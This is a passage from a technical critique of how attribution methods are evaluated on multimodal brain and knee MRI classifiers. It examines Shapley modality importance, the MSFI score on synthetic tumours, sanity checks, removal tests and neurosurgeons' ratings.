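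The second bracket is the gain from adding m to the subset c. The first is a weight, equal to the probability that exactly the members of c are already present when m is added, if the modalities are added one at a time in random order. With four modalities, T1C is added first in a quarter of the orders and last in another quarter, so those two gains each have a weight of 1/4. The gains from adding T1C to the three subsets with one other modality and the three with two others each have a weight of 1/12. To calculate all four values, researchers need the network's results for 16 subsets.

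The values add up to v(all modalities) − v(no modalities), so the rule divides the whole gain among the modalities. The result depends on what v measures. *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Learning via Conformal Shapley Intervals* (2026) notes that multimodal work typically uses predictive performance. Jin and colleagues used test-set accuracy for the brain tumour networks. Another option is the score for a single image.

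For the network with S = 2a + b, suppose that a missing cue counts as 0. With two modalities the formula reduces to

φ(T1C) = ½ [v(T1C) − v(none)] + ½ [v(both) − v(FLAIR)]

Suppose an image has irregular tumours on both scans, and the score is 0 with neither scan, 2 with T1C alone, 1 with FLAIR alone and 3 with both. T1C's Shapley value is the average of what it adds without FLAIR (2 − 0 = 2) and with FLAIR (3 − 1 = 2), which is 2. The same calculation gives FLAIR a value of 1.

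Now let v be accuracy, with the cues as reliable as in the synthetic dataset. With no scans the network guesses and is right half the time. T1C alone gives an accuracy of 1, FLAIR alone gives 0.7 and both together give 1. The Shapley values are

φ(T1C) = ½ (1 − 0.5) + ½ (1 − 0.7) = 0.4

φ(FLAIR) = ½ (0.7 − 0.5) + ½ (1 − 1) = 0.1

The table compares this network with one that ignores FLAIR completely. Each cell gives the value for T1C first, then the value for FLAIR.

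| Measure | Score 2a + b | Score a |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict test | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Shapley values of the score | 2 and 1 | 1 and 0 |
| Shapley values of accuracy | 0.4 and 0.1 | 0.5 and 0 |

Both kinds of Shapley value can distinguish the two networks, but the conflict test can't. The two kinds assign FLAIR different importance because they measure different things. The values based on the score are the better reference for judging an attribution map, since the map also explains the score. FLAIR's 0.1 comes entirely from the case in which T1C is missing, which never happens when the network classifies a complete set of scans.

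All of these calculations keep the trained network fixed. They describe how that network uses a modality, not the effect of retraining without it, as *Lluna* (2026) points out for its own Shapley values. A new network trained only on FLAIR should reach about 70% accuracy, but this would show what information FLAIR contains, not whether the original network uses it.

Some versions of the Shapley value blur that distinction. In *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) introduced one called SAGE, which measures how much predictive power each feature gives a model. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) argues that such values can credit a feature the model doesn't use because it is correlated with one the model does use. For example, the network with the score a doesn't use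 FLAIR, but if T1C is missing and the analyst fills it in with the best guess from FLAIR, the network will be right 70% of the time. FLAIR then gets 0.1, the same as in the network that does use it.

### What replaces a missing scan

A network built for four scans can't run on two, so computing v(c) requires something in place of the missing scans. Jin and colleagues replaced them with zeros, which makes them completely black. This is common practice, and *Modality-Aware SAM* (2025) does the same.

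In the worked example, 0 was neutral because it lay halfway between round and irregular. A black image may not be neutral to a real network. It has no irregular edge, for instance, so the network might respond as if the tumour were round. If a missing cue counts as −1 instead of 0, the accuracy-based values for 2a + b change from 0.4 and 0.1 to 0.5 and 0, and FLAIR appears to be unused. The score-based values double to 4 and 2 for an image with two irregular tumours, and are both 0 for an image with two round ones, because removing a scan then does not change the network's score.

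The effect can be large in networks trained on real scans. In the 2021 paper by Jin and colleagues, the four Shapley values add up to about 0.70 for one network and 0.03 for another, although the two classify 91% and 82% of complete scans correctly. The values must add up to the accuracy on complete scans minus the accuracy on blank ones, so the networks must have scored about 20% and 80% on blank scans. Those figures match the shares of low-grade and high-grade patients, so evidently the first network classified every blank scan as low-grade and the second classified every one as high-grade. Jin and colleagues suggest that poor training may explain the second network's small values, but most of the difference between the totals comes from its output on blank scans.

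The researchers also tried replacing the missing modality's non-zero values with values sampled from outside the lesion instead of zeros, and found that the ranking and magnitude of the Shapley values stayed the same. This makes it less likely that the ranking was caused by the all-zero image being black. But if they sampled each voxel separately, the result would be brain-shaped noise, which is also unlike any scan in the training data.

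Values substituted for missing data can even receive attribution as if they were real measurements. Kamalov (2026), in *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis*, hid some of the test results of 307 patients with mild cognitive impairment from models that predict Alzheimer's dementia. The study compared five methods of handling the missing data. Depending on the method, an average of 12% to 23% of the Shapley attribution went to the hidden results.

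More recent work on medical images uses a replacement with a medical meaning. In *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025) set three conditions for the baseline image from which Integrated Gradients starts. It should contain no evidence of the disease according to the network, look like a plausible scan, and stay close to the patient's own. They used generative models to make a healthy version of each patient's image. Integrated Gradients multiplies by the difference between the image and the baseline, so pixels that are the same in both get zero attribution. A black baseline can therefore miss disease that shows up as dark pixels, because the difference there is close to zero. On three medical datasets, healthy baselines gave more faithful maps than black, blurred or noisy ones.

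Hasić and colleagues apply a similar idea to whole modalities. They generate an altered image and text that change the model's answer, then restore the original image or text and record how the score changes. The result depends on which alterations the search finds. Another approach is to build a model that can handle missing inputs. In *Reliability-Aware Multimodal Sentiment Prediction Under Local Modality Missingness* (2026), the model learns a default output for when every modality is missing, and the Shapley calculation starts from that output. This doesn't help with a network already trained without such a default.

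The generator starts from a healthy slice, so every synthetic tumour image has a healthy version. That version may not be a neutral baseline, however, because the network trained only on slices with tumours. A safer replacement is the other kind of tumour, since both versions would resemble images from the training set. Researchers could change the tumour's shape on FLAIR from round to irregular, leave the other scans and the surrounding brain unchanged, and record how much the score changes. For the network with S = 2a + b, this swap changes the score by 2, and the same swap on T1C changes it by 4. A network that ignores FLAIR would not respond to the FLAIR swap.

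## How sixteen attribution methods scored on the planted signal

Based on the conflict test, Jin and colleagues gave T1C a modality importance of 1 and the other three modalities 0. They could score each attribution map using these values and the lesion masks that the tumour generator supplied for all the synthetic tumours.

Their score is modality-specific feature importance, or MSFI. For each modality, it takes the share of the map's heat (the sum of its values) that lies inside the lesion mask. It then averages these shares, with modality importance as the weight:

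MSFI = [Σₘ φₘ · (Hₘ / Tₘ)] / Σₘ φₘ

Here φₘ is the importance of modality m, Tₘ is the total heat on that modality, and Hₘ is the heat inside the mask. The score lies between 0 and 1. Suppose a network relies on T1C twice as much as on FLAIR and does not use the other scans, so φ is 1 for T1C and 0.5 for FLAIR. A map with 60% of its T1C heat and 30% of its FLAIR heat inside the tumour scores (0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3)/1.5 = 0.5.

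MSFI penalises a map only for highlighting areas outside the mask, so a map that highlights a third of the tumour and nothing else scores 1. Jin and colleagues wanted this property because it lets researchers use rough masks, such as boxes around the lesion. The more common intersection over union, which divides the overlap between map and mask by their combined area, also penalises missed parts of the lesion and needs exact outlines.

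Before scoring, Jin and colleagues capped the top 1% of each map's values, set negative values to zero and rescaled the rest from 0 to 1. They dropped negative values because these mean different things in different methods and users in a pilot study found them hard to interpret. Their 2022 paper adds a final Gaussian blur, which the 2021 paper doesn't mention.

The cap can change a score considerably. For example, a tumour might cover 3,000 pixels of a 256 × 256 T1C map. If 500 of those pixels have a value of 100 and every other pixel in the map has a value of 1, the map scores 0.46 without the cap. The top 1% of the map is about 655 pixels, so the cap reduces all 500 high values to 1, which makes the map uniform and lowers its score to 0.05. Real maps are rarely this extreme, but the cap puts methods that concentrate attribution on a few pixels at a disadvantage.

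### The scores

The table gives the mean MSFI on the synthetic test images, the standard deviation across images, and the time needed to compute one map.

| Method | Mean MSFI | Standard deviation | Seconds per map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.9 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.42 | 0.29 | 1.2 |
| Input × Gradient | 0.23 | 0.14 | 1.1 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.22 | 0.23 | 2.2 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.22 | 0.19 | 49 |
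| Gradient SHAP | 0.22 | 0.19 | 5.0 |
| Occlusion | 0.22 | 0.25 | 27 |
| Feature Ablation | 0.19 | 0.23 | 58 |
| Gradient | 0.19 | 0.13 | 1.1 |
| Shapley Value Sampling | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1,595 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.08 | 0.08 | 93 |
| Feature Permutation | 0.08 | 0.07 | 15 |
| LIME | 0.05 | 0.07 | 154 |
| Deconvolution | 0.04 | 0.02 | 1.3 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.03 | 0.02 | 9.5 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.3 |

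Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM scored well above the rest. The two are closely related, since Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the Guided Backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map. Shapley Value Sampling took almost 27 minutes per map and scored lower than the plain gradient, which took about a second.

For several methods the standard deviation is as large as the mean. Since scores cannot fall below zero, this implies that many images scored close to zero and some scored much higher. Occlusion, for example, would have the same mean and standard deviation if 44% of the images scored 0.5 and the rest scored 0. A doctor looking at a single map could not tell whether its score was high or low.

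In the Friedman test by Jin and colleagues, the methods' ranks were too consistent across images to be due to chance (p < 0.001). They followed it with a Nemenyi test, which compares the average ranks of each pair of methods. With k methods and N images, two average ranks must differ by at least

q · √(k(k + 1) / 6N)

where q is a constant that allows for the number of comparisons. For sixteen methods and 103 images, the fewest that fit the Friedman result, the threshold is about 2.3 places at the 5% level. Guided Backpropagation was the only method that ranked significantly above all the others (p < 0.01).

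A figure in the 2021 paper by Jin and colleagues also marks Guided Grad-CAM as a top method. This doesn't conflict with the other account, because the figure marks every method that is not significantly different from the best two, so the second-place method gets a mark automatically.

Jin and colleagues concluded that the methods were not faithful enough for clinical use, and their later poster repeats that all of them failed. Their reasons from the synthetic experiment were that no method averaged above 0.5 and that scores varied widely between images. But they also acknowledge that no benchmark exists for how high a score should be. Judging whether 0.49 is poor or 0.22 is respectable requires knowing what the score measures in this dataset and what an uninformative map would score.

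### Only the heat on T1C counts

With an importance of 1 for T1C and 0 for everything else, three of the four terms in the formula vanish:

MSFI = H(T1C) / T(T1C)

The score is now the share of the T1C heat that lies inside the T1C tumour. Heat on T1, T2 and FLAIR has no effect, because the formula divides each modality's heat by that modality's total before applying the weights. All the papers that define MSFI give the same formula.

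A map with 99% of its heat on FLAIR therefore scores 1.0, provided that the remaining 1% is inside the tumour on T1C. A map with all its heat on T1C, 60% of it inside the tumour, scores only 0.6. If the network relies on T1C, the first map scores higher even though it puts almost all its heat on the wrong modality. If a map has no heat on T1C, the formula divides zero by zero and gives no score.

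Jin and colleagues write that the experiment tests faithfulness both to the modality and to the feature within it, but with these weights it tests only the feature. Their 2021 paper describes the result more accurately, as a failure of most methods to highlight the tumour on T1C.

Grad-CAM came last, with an MSFI score of 0.02, because almost all of its heat was outside the tumour. MSFI does not lower a method's score for giving all four scans the same map. If Grad-CAM's shared map had been confined to the tumour, the copy on T1C would have scored close to 1. Kernel SHAP and Feature Permutation also lost nothing by using one map for all the scans.

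A better score would divide by the heat on all the modalities together. Let hₘ be the heat inside the tumour on modality m as a share of all the heat in the map, and let wₘ be the modality's importance as a share of the total importance. One possible score is

G = Σₘ min(hₘ, wₘ)

If a network relies only on T1C, G is the share of all heat that lies in the T1C tumour. If it relies on T1C and FLAIR in a ratio of two to one, a map scores 1 only if two-thirds of its heat is in the T1C tumour and one-third is in the FLAIR tumour. The table compares the two scores on four invented maps for a network that relies only on T1C.

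| Map | MSFI | G |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of heat in the T1C tumour, 99% on FLAIR | 1.0 | 0.01 |
| All heat on T1C, 60% inside the tumour | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| The same picture copied onto all four scans | 0.6 | 0.15 |
| Equal heat on every pixel of every scan | 0.05 | 0.01 |

Researchers using G would have to cap and rescale the four parts of a map together, because rescaling each scan's heat separately would erase the differences between modalities that G measures.

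In the synthetic experiment, G equals MSFI multiplied by the share of heat on T1C, so the published MSFI scores are upper limits on G. Guided Backpropagation would have a G of 0.49 if all its heat were on T1C, but 0.12 if the heat were spread equally over the four scans. The papers don't report which case is closer to the truth. Jin and colleagues used a separate measure to compare the heat on different modalities for real patients, but their tables don't include that measure for the synthetic images.

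### What an uninformative map would score

A map with the same value at every pixel gets an MSFI score equal to the fraction of the image that the mask covers. The score a method can get by chance therefore depends only on the mask's area, although Jin and colleagues describe MSFI as less dependent on that area than intersection over union is.

By default, the generator by Kim and colleagues sets a tumour's outer radius to the largest of three random numbers between 0 and 40 pixels, so the squared radius averages 0.6 × 40² = 960. Tumours therefore cover an average of π × 960 ≈ 3,000 pixels, or 4.6% of a 256 × 256 image, with a standard deviation of 2.0 percentage points, and a uniform map should score about 0.05.

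The estimate assumes that Jin and colleagues kept the default radii, that the mask covers the whole tumour, including the swelling, and that the finished outline encloses about the same area as the circle. The true average is probably somewhat below 4.6%, because the program rejects tumours that extend beyond the brain, and large tumours are more likely to do so.

Four methods did no better than a uniform map would: LIME (0.05), Deconvolution (0.04), SmoothGrad (0.03) and Grad-CAM (0.02). Deconvolution and SmoothGrad also have a standard deviation of 0.02, the same as a uniform map would get because the tumours vary in size. Guided Backpropagation scored 0.49, far above chance, which means that the average pixel inside the tumour has about 20 times as much heat as the average pixel outside it.

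For some methods, 0.05 is too low a bar. Input × Gradient gives no heat to the black background around the head because the brightness there is zero. Integrated Gradients does the same when it starts from a black image, as it did here. Jin and colleagues also excluded the background from the segments used by LIME and the other segment-based methods. A map that spreads its heat evenly over the brain scores about 0.14 if the brain fills a third of the frame.

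Integrated Gradients' score of 0.22 is only modestly above the chance level of 0.14, and LIME, Kernel SHAP, Feature Permutation and Shapley Value Sampling all score below chance. The one-third figure is a guess, but researchers could replace it by counting the non-black pixels in the test images. They could then report each method's score next to that of an even map over the same brain.

### Why the scores differ

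Much of the difference between Guided Backpropagation, Gradient and Deconvolution comes from how they handle ReLU, a step that replaces negative values with zero after most layers of a network such as DenseNet121. Each method traces a signal g backward from the prediction, but uses a different rule for when g passes through a ReLU whose original input was z.

| Method | Condition for passing g backward |
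|---|---|
| Gradient | z > 0 |
| Deconvolution | g > 0 |
| Guided Backpropagation | z > 0 and g > 0 |

Gradient passes back both positive and negative signals, which partly cancel and leave a noisy map. Guided Backpropagation passes back only positive signals, and only through units that were active for the image. This avoids the cancellation, so its maps show clean lines where the image has strong local features, such as the boundary of a painted tumour.

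Deconvolution's ReLU rule does not use z, so it does not depend on which units the image activated. In a standard DenseNet121, the only other step whose backward pass depends on the image is a max-pooling step near the input, which keeps the largest value in each small neighbourhood. If the software applies the rule to every ReLU, the signal passed backward to that step is the same for all images with the same predicted class. The map can then hardly depend on where the tumour is, which would explain why its score is so close to that of a uniform map.

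Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, Gradient SHAP and Input × Gradient all scored 0.22 or 0.23. Jin and colleagues used an all-black image as the baseline for the first three, and Input × Gradient implies the same baseline. Their small advantage over Gradient's 0.19 may not come from locating the tumour better. If 15% of Gradient's heat lay on the black background, removing it would raise the score to 0.22. A black baseline also gives little heat to dark pixels, and the core of a tumour is often dark on T1C.

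SmoothGrad's score is harder to explain, because it should give cleaner maps than Gradient but scored 0.03 to Gradient's 0.19. The noise it adds to the image may have hidden the tumour's outline, so that the gradients depended little on the outline. Jin and colleagues don't give the noise level in their description of the settings. Running SmoothGrad at several noise levels would test this explanation, because its score should approach Gradient's as the noise approaches zero.

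The coarseness of Grad-CAM's map can't fully explain its score of 0.02. Jin and colleagues took the activations from DenseNet121's last convolutional layer, which for an image of this size has a grid of 8 × 8 cells, each covering 32 × 32 pixels. If Grad-CAM had spread its heat evenly over a block of 4 × 4 cells around an average tumour, it would have scored 3,000/16,384, or about 0.18. To score as low as it did, it must have put most of its heat somewhere else.

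Guided Grad-CAM scored 0.42, even though multiplying the Guided Backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM map that is nearly empty at the tumour should have ruined it. Grad-CAM's heat may have been mostly on the black background, where Guided Backpropagation has little heat to multiply, with some of the remainder at the tumour. Guided Grad-CAM's larger standard deviation is consistent with this, since the product loses the tumour in any image where the Grad-CAM map is zero there.

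All the perturbation methods except Occlusion remove superpixels, segments that Jin and colleagues computed by grouping similar neighbouring pixels. These segments tend to follow visible boundaries, so blacking out all the segments that make up a tumour leaves a black hole shaped like the tumour. Because the planted cue is tumour shape, a network that relies on it may give the same answer as before. If it does, the method assigns those segments little importance even though the network relied on them.

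Feature Ablation removes one segment at a time. Removing part of a round tumour makes it irregular, so the prediction should change. LIME, Kernel SHAP and Shapley Value Sampling remove many segments together, and each altered image contains many black patches with irregular edges of their own. Feature Ablation scored 0.19 and the other three between 0.05 and 0.10, which is consistent with this explanation. Filling the gaps with healthy tissue from the original slice would remove the outlines of the patches and show whether they caused the difference in scores.

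Occlusion produces blurred maps because any window that overlaps the tumour's edge can change the prediction, and the method attributes part of that change to every pixel under the window. With a window 16 pixels wide, heat can extend 16 pixels beyond an average tumour, which has a radius of 31 pixels. If the heat were even across this enlarged disc, the score would be (31/47)² ≈ 0.44, even though all the heat came from real effects on the prediction. Jin and colleagues tried several window sizes to balance detail against computing time.

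### Did Guided Backpropagation only trace edges?

An edge filter marks places where brightness changes sharply. It has no access to the network, so its output can't explain a prediction, but it would still highlight the sharp edges of a synthetic tumour.

A rough calculation shows how well it might do. The three circles that define a tumour have average radii of 30, 20 and 10 pixels, so their outlines are about 188, 126 and 63 pixels long. The inner two lie wholly inside the mask. Heat along the outer one falls half inside and half outside. If the brain fills a third of the frame and is roughly circular, its own outline adds another 524 pixels outside the mask. With equal heat along every edge, the filter scores

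(94 + 126 + 63) / (188 + 126 + 63 + 524) ≈ 0.31

That is higher than the scores of fourteen of the sixteen methods. The score rises to 0.44 if the tumour's edges are twice as strong as the brain's outline, and to 0.51 if they are three times as strong. The calculation leaves out the folds of the brain and the ventricles, which would lower all three figures. Even so, a program that ignores the network could plausibly match Guided Backpropagation's 0.49.

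By the same reasoning, a score of 0.49 is weaker evidence of failure than it seems. A network that distinguishes round from irregular tumours needs to use the outline, and a faithful map might put half its attribution just inside the outline and half just outside. Such a map would score about 0.5, so the score can't distinguish a good explanation from the output of a good edge filter.

Two papers give independent reasons to suspect the edge filter. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backward, and recomputed the maps. A map that explains the original network's predictions should change, because the randomised network can no longer classify anything. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed this check because their maps stayed much the same when the later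 layers became random. A second check used networks trained with randomly shuffled labels. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) argued mathematically in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* that Guided Backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image.

In their 2021 paper, Jin and colleagues cite the randomisation checks and report that only Gradient and SmoothGrad passed, out of seven methods. Adebayo and colleagues counted Grad-CAM as passing too. The two best methods on the synthetic tumours failed the checks, while Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad, which passed, came last. These results are compatible because passing means that a map depends on what the network learned, and such a map may still highlight the wrong place. A map that fails may highlight the right place because the important object happens to have strong edges.

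Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the choice of tasks confounded the results of the sanity checks, and they built simple tasks on which some of the original conclusions appear to be artefacts. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) argue in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations* that some similarity between the maps is to be expected, because randomising the later layers leaves the earlier ones intact and channels with strong activations tend to keep contributing strongly to the output. They also show that uninformative, noisy maps can do well on the checks. These objections weaken the case for ranking methods by how much their maps change, but they don't establish that Guided Backpropagation is faithful.

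A more direct test on the synthetic tumours would be to compute MSFI for an edge filter on T1C and for Guided Backpropagation on a DenseNet121 with random weights. If either scored near 0.49, Guided Backpropagation's lead would be weak evidence about the trained network. The published tables include neither control.

The heat on FLAIR would also help distinguish a faithful map from an edge filter. The tumour has clear edges on FLAIR, so an edge filter would highlight it there as well as on T1C, whereas a faithful map of a network that uses only T1C would leave FLAIR nearly empty. The planted cue was designed to make this comparison possible, but MSFI discards it by giving FLAIR a weight of zero.

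### Newer methods

The synthetic scores date from 2021. The two papers from 2022 repeat them to the second decimal, and the 2023 article by Jin and colleagues explains how to run the methods but adds no new scores. All sixteen methods date from 2019 or earlier. The results come from one dataset and one type of network. Jin and colleagues excluded networks with built-in explanations, such as attention, because each explanation works only with its own network design, which would have made it hard to separate the quality of the explanation from the quality of the network.

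Testing newer methods on these images would require changing the score first. For example, Geiger and colleagues' version of Integrated Gradients uses a healthy baseline, which the synthetic dataset can supply for every image. If the generator leaves the rest of the brain unchanged, the image and its baseline are identical outside the tumour, so all the heat falls inside it. MSFI is then 1.0 as long as there is any positive heat on T1C, even for a network with random weights.

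## Whether the synthetic results agree with real scans and physicians' ratings

A score on synthetic tumours is useful mainly if it predicts which attribution methods work on patients' scans. Jin and colleagues therefore ran the same sixteen methods on scans of real gliomas, and twelve of them on real knee scans.

### Gliomas and knees

For the gliomas, Jin and colleagues trained a three-dimensional network with six convolutional layers on BraTS 2020. They kept 20% of the 369 patients for testing and trained five copies of the network that differed only in their random starting weights. The copies averaged 89.5% accuracy, about ten percentage points better than always answering "high-grade". In their earlier 2022 paper, they had used five other networks, each trained and tested on a different split of the patients.

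The knee scans came from MRNet, a public dataset. The task was to tell whether the meniscus, a pad of cartilage in the joint, was torn. Here the three modalities are views of the knee from the front, the side and above. Jin and colleagues used the network design that took third place in the MRNet competition. Their five copies of the network had an average AUC of 0.79 on the test set. AUC is the probability that a network scores a torn meniscus higher than an intact one, so guessing would give 0.5.

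Neither dataset has a planted cue, so the researchers instead compared each map with the network's behaviour in two ways.

### Do the maps rank the modalities correctly?

The modality test starts from the Shapley value of each modality, based on accuracy for the gliomas and on AUC for the knees. Jin and colleagues added up the positive heat that a map placed on each modality and checked whether the totals put the modalities in the same order as the Shapley values. They measured the match with Kendall's tau:

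τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

A tau of 1 means identical rankings, 0 means no relationship, and −1 means reversed rankings. The study's version adjusts for ties. Four MRI modalities form six pairs, so a map that swaps two neighbours in the ranking gets one pair wrong and has a tau of (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67.

The swap lowers the score by the same amount wherever it happens in the ranking. In an example from the 2021 paper, the rescaled importance was 1 for T1C, 0.79 for FLAIR, 0.12 for T1 and 0 for T2. A map that swapped T1 and T2, which hardly mattered, would score no better than one that swapped T1C and FLAIR. The Shapley ranking also describes the network's accuracy over all the test patients, whereas each map explains one prediction. If the network relied most on FLAIR for one patient, a faithful map would disagree with the Shapley ranking.

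### Removing the highlighted features

The feature-removal test deletes the parts of a scan that a map marks as important, starting with the highest scores, and tracks how the network's performance falls. Jin and colleagues replaced the deleted parts with zeros in the brain scans and with the modality's average value in the knee scans. They plotted performance against the share removed and measured the area under this perturbation curve (AUPC). With a good map, performance falls quickly, so the AUPC is small.

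They then shuffled each map's values at random, repeated the test, and took the difference:

ΔAUPC = AUPC(shuffled map) − AUPC(real map)

For one glioma network, the area was 0.18 for Shapley Value Sampling and 0.87 for its shuffled version. The difference, ΔAUPC, is 0.68 when calculated from the unrounded areas. A map that is no better than its shuffled version scores 0.

The table lists the averages in order of synthetic score. A dash means either that the method gave one map for all four brain scans and so could not rank them, or that the researchers did not run it on the knees.

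| Method | Synthetic MSFI | Glioma: removal | Glioma: modality ranking | Knee: removal | Knee: modality ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.57 | −0.04 | −0.44 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.56 | – | – |
| Input × Gradient | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.64 | −0.05 | −0.35 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.60 | – | – |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.63 | −0.04 | 0.24 |
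| Gradient SHAP | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.64 | −0.02 | −0.29 |
| Occlusion | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.58 | −0.01 | −0.32 |
| Feature Ablation | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.60 | −0.02 | 0.05 |
| Gradient | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.49 | −0.05 | −0.52 |
| Shapley Value Sampling | 0.10 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.00 | 0.35 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.08 | 0.31 | – | 0.00 | 0.33 |
| Feature Permutation | 0.08 | −0.03 | – | – | – |
| LIME | 0.05 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.00 | 0.35 |
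| Deconvolution | 0.04 | 0.38 | 0.46 | −0.04 | −0.47 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.03 | 0.48 | 0.72 | −0.05 | −0.43 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.02 | 0.22 | – | – | – |

Jin and colleagues say that only Guided Backpropagation did better than the other methods at both the feature level and the modality level on gliomas. Their table doesn't support the modality claim, because eight of the other twelve methods have a higher modality score.

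The removal scores also need caution because they may depend on how a network classifies a black volume, which is all that remains after the last deletion. The Shapley values in the 2021 paper implied that some glioma networks classify a black volume as "low-grade", which is right for about 20% of patients, and others as "high-grade", which is right for about 80%. The average accuracy of 0.18 in the example suggests that the network switched to "low-grade" almost immediately. Accuracy may fall much less for a network that classifies a black volume as "high-grade", so an equally good map of that network could get a far lower ΔAUPC.

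The shuffled map may also be too easy to beat. The main text of the paper doesn't specify whether the shuffling included the black background. If it did, most of the random deletions would change nothing, because a brain fills roughly 15% of a BraTS volume (240 × 240 × 155 mm). A map that marked the whole brain evenly, made without access to the network, would erase the entire brain after about 15% of the deletions. If accuracy stayed at 0.87 until then and dropped to 0.2 afterwards, the area would be 0.15 × 0.87 + 0.85 × 0.2 ≈ 0.30, and the ΔAUPC would be 0.57, higher than the average for any of the sixteen methods.

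On the knee scans, all twelve methods scored between −0.05 and 0, and Jin and colleagues conclude that the maps were no better than random ones. But the example curves have areas between 0.70 and 0.78 for both real and shuffled maps, not far below the AUC for complete scans. Performance evidently held up through most of the removal, regardless of which pixels were removed first. The maps may be bad, or the network may have so much overlapping evidence that this test can't distinguish good maps from bad ones.

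### The rankings do not match

When Jin and colleagues ranked the methods by their average scores, the synthetic ranking showed almost no correlation with the removal ranking on real gliomas (tau = −0.05, p = 0.82) or with the modality ranking (tau = 0.08, p = 0.77). Only about 57 of the 120 pairs of methods were in the same order in the synthetic and removal rankings. LIME and SmoothGrad were among the five best methods at removal, but on the synthetic tumours they scored no better than a uniform map would.

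The glioma results did not hold for the knee data either. Tau was 0.24 for the removal test (p = 0.31) and 0.13 for the modality test (p = 0.65).

Sixteen methods is a small sample for this test, so tau would have to exceed about 0.36 to be significant at the 5% level, or about 0.41 with the thirteen methods in the modality test. Rough 95% intervals run from −0.41 to 0.31 for removal and from −0.33 to 0.49 for modality ranking. A strong correlation is therefore unlikely, but a moderate one is possible. The true intervals are probably wider, because the methods are not independent. Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP, DeepLIFT and Input × Gradient are closely related and have similar scores on all three brain tumour tests.

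The published scores can be used to check whether the synthetic images are misleading, because the researchers also computed MSFI on the real gliomas, using the BraTS tumour outlines as masks. The table gives Kendall's tau for other pairs of rankings from the two 2022 papers. The values are approximate because the published scores are rounded. The ranking for real MSFI uses each method's median on correctly graded scans.

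| Rankings compared | Methods | Tau |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic MSFI and real MSFI | 16 | 0.68 |
| Real MSFI and real removal | 16 | 0.02 |
| Real removal and real modality ranking | 13 | −0.26 |
| Real removal, earlier and later networks | 16 | 0.48 |
| Real modality ranking, earlier and later networks | 13 | 0.00 |

MSFI ranks the methods similarly on synthetic and real tumours, but on the real tumours its scores are unrelated to those from the removal test, even though both used the same networks. So the mismatch is mostly between the two measures, not between synthetic and real images. MSFI favours heatmaps that highlight the tumour, while the removal test favours heatmaps that highlight whatever changes the network's prediction, even if it lies outside the tumour.

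A more basic problem with the modality test is that its ranking of the methods on the earlier glioma networks is unrelated to its ranking on the later ones, although the task and the source of the scans were the same. Rankings this inconsistent can't be expected to agree with the synthetic scores. The removal test is more consistent, so its disagreement with the synthetic scores is harder to dismiss.

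None of this shows that high synthetic scores identify faithful methods. The 0.68 means that a method that concentrates its heatmap inside artificial tumours tends to do the same with real ones, and a plain edge filter might do both. The papers don't report running the removal test on the synthetic images. If it ranked the methods the same way there as on real gliomas, the images would be a reasonable substitute for real scans and MSFI would be the source of the disagreement.

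Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the removal test treats features as independent, which pixels are not, and that researchers have no agreed way to fill the gaps it leaves. They call the modality test too coarse for medical images. They also say it is unknown how well conclusions from synthetic data apply to real patients, since both the images and the networks differ.

### What the neurosurgeons' ratings measure

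The group also asked neurosurgeons to rate the maps. In the 2021 paper, one neurosurgeon rated the sixteen methods and gave SmoothGrad the highest score, 0.95 out of 1.

For their next paper, Jin and colleagues recruited five neurosurgical residents and a fellow for a one-hour survey. The participants saw the network's predictions for two patients, one graded correctly and one incorrectly, along with slice-by-slice videos of the scans and maps. They rated how closely the highlighted areas matched their own clinical judgement. The *Guidelines* paper extended the study to 30 neurosurgeons.

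| | 6 neurosurgeons | 30 neurosurgeons |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of average rating with MSFI | 0.43 | 0.59 |
| Correlation with share of heat in the tumour, unweighted | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| Agreement between raters (Krippendorff's alpha) | 0.16 | 0.53 |

MSFI predicts the ratings moderately well. Its correlation of 0.59 means that it accounts for about a third of the variation in the average ratings. Some of the increase from 0.43 is expected, since averaging over more people reduces noise. The surgeons told the researchers that they care which scan a map emphasises, but weighting the modalities by importance, which distinguishes MSFI from the simpler measure, barely changed the correlations.

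Krippendorff's alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In both studies it was below 0.667, a common minimum for reliable ratings. Fleiss' kappa, another measure of agreement, was close to zero in both. Kappa normally treats ratings as unrelated categories, so 70 and 75 count as complete disagreement, which may explain why it is so much lower than alpha in the larger study.

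*Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation* (Jin, Fatehi and colleagues, 2024) shows how much individual surgeons differ. This later study overlaps with the study of 30, since some interview remarks appear in both papers. Surgeons gave 744 ratings of 25 SmoothGrad maps on a scale from 0 to 10. The standard deviation was 2.92 across all ratings and at least 2.39 for each map, so at least two-thirds of the variance (2.39²/2.92² ≈ 0.67) came from surgeons disagreeing about the same map.

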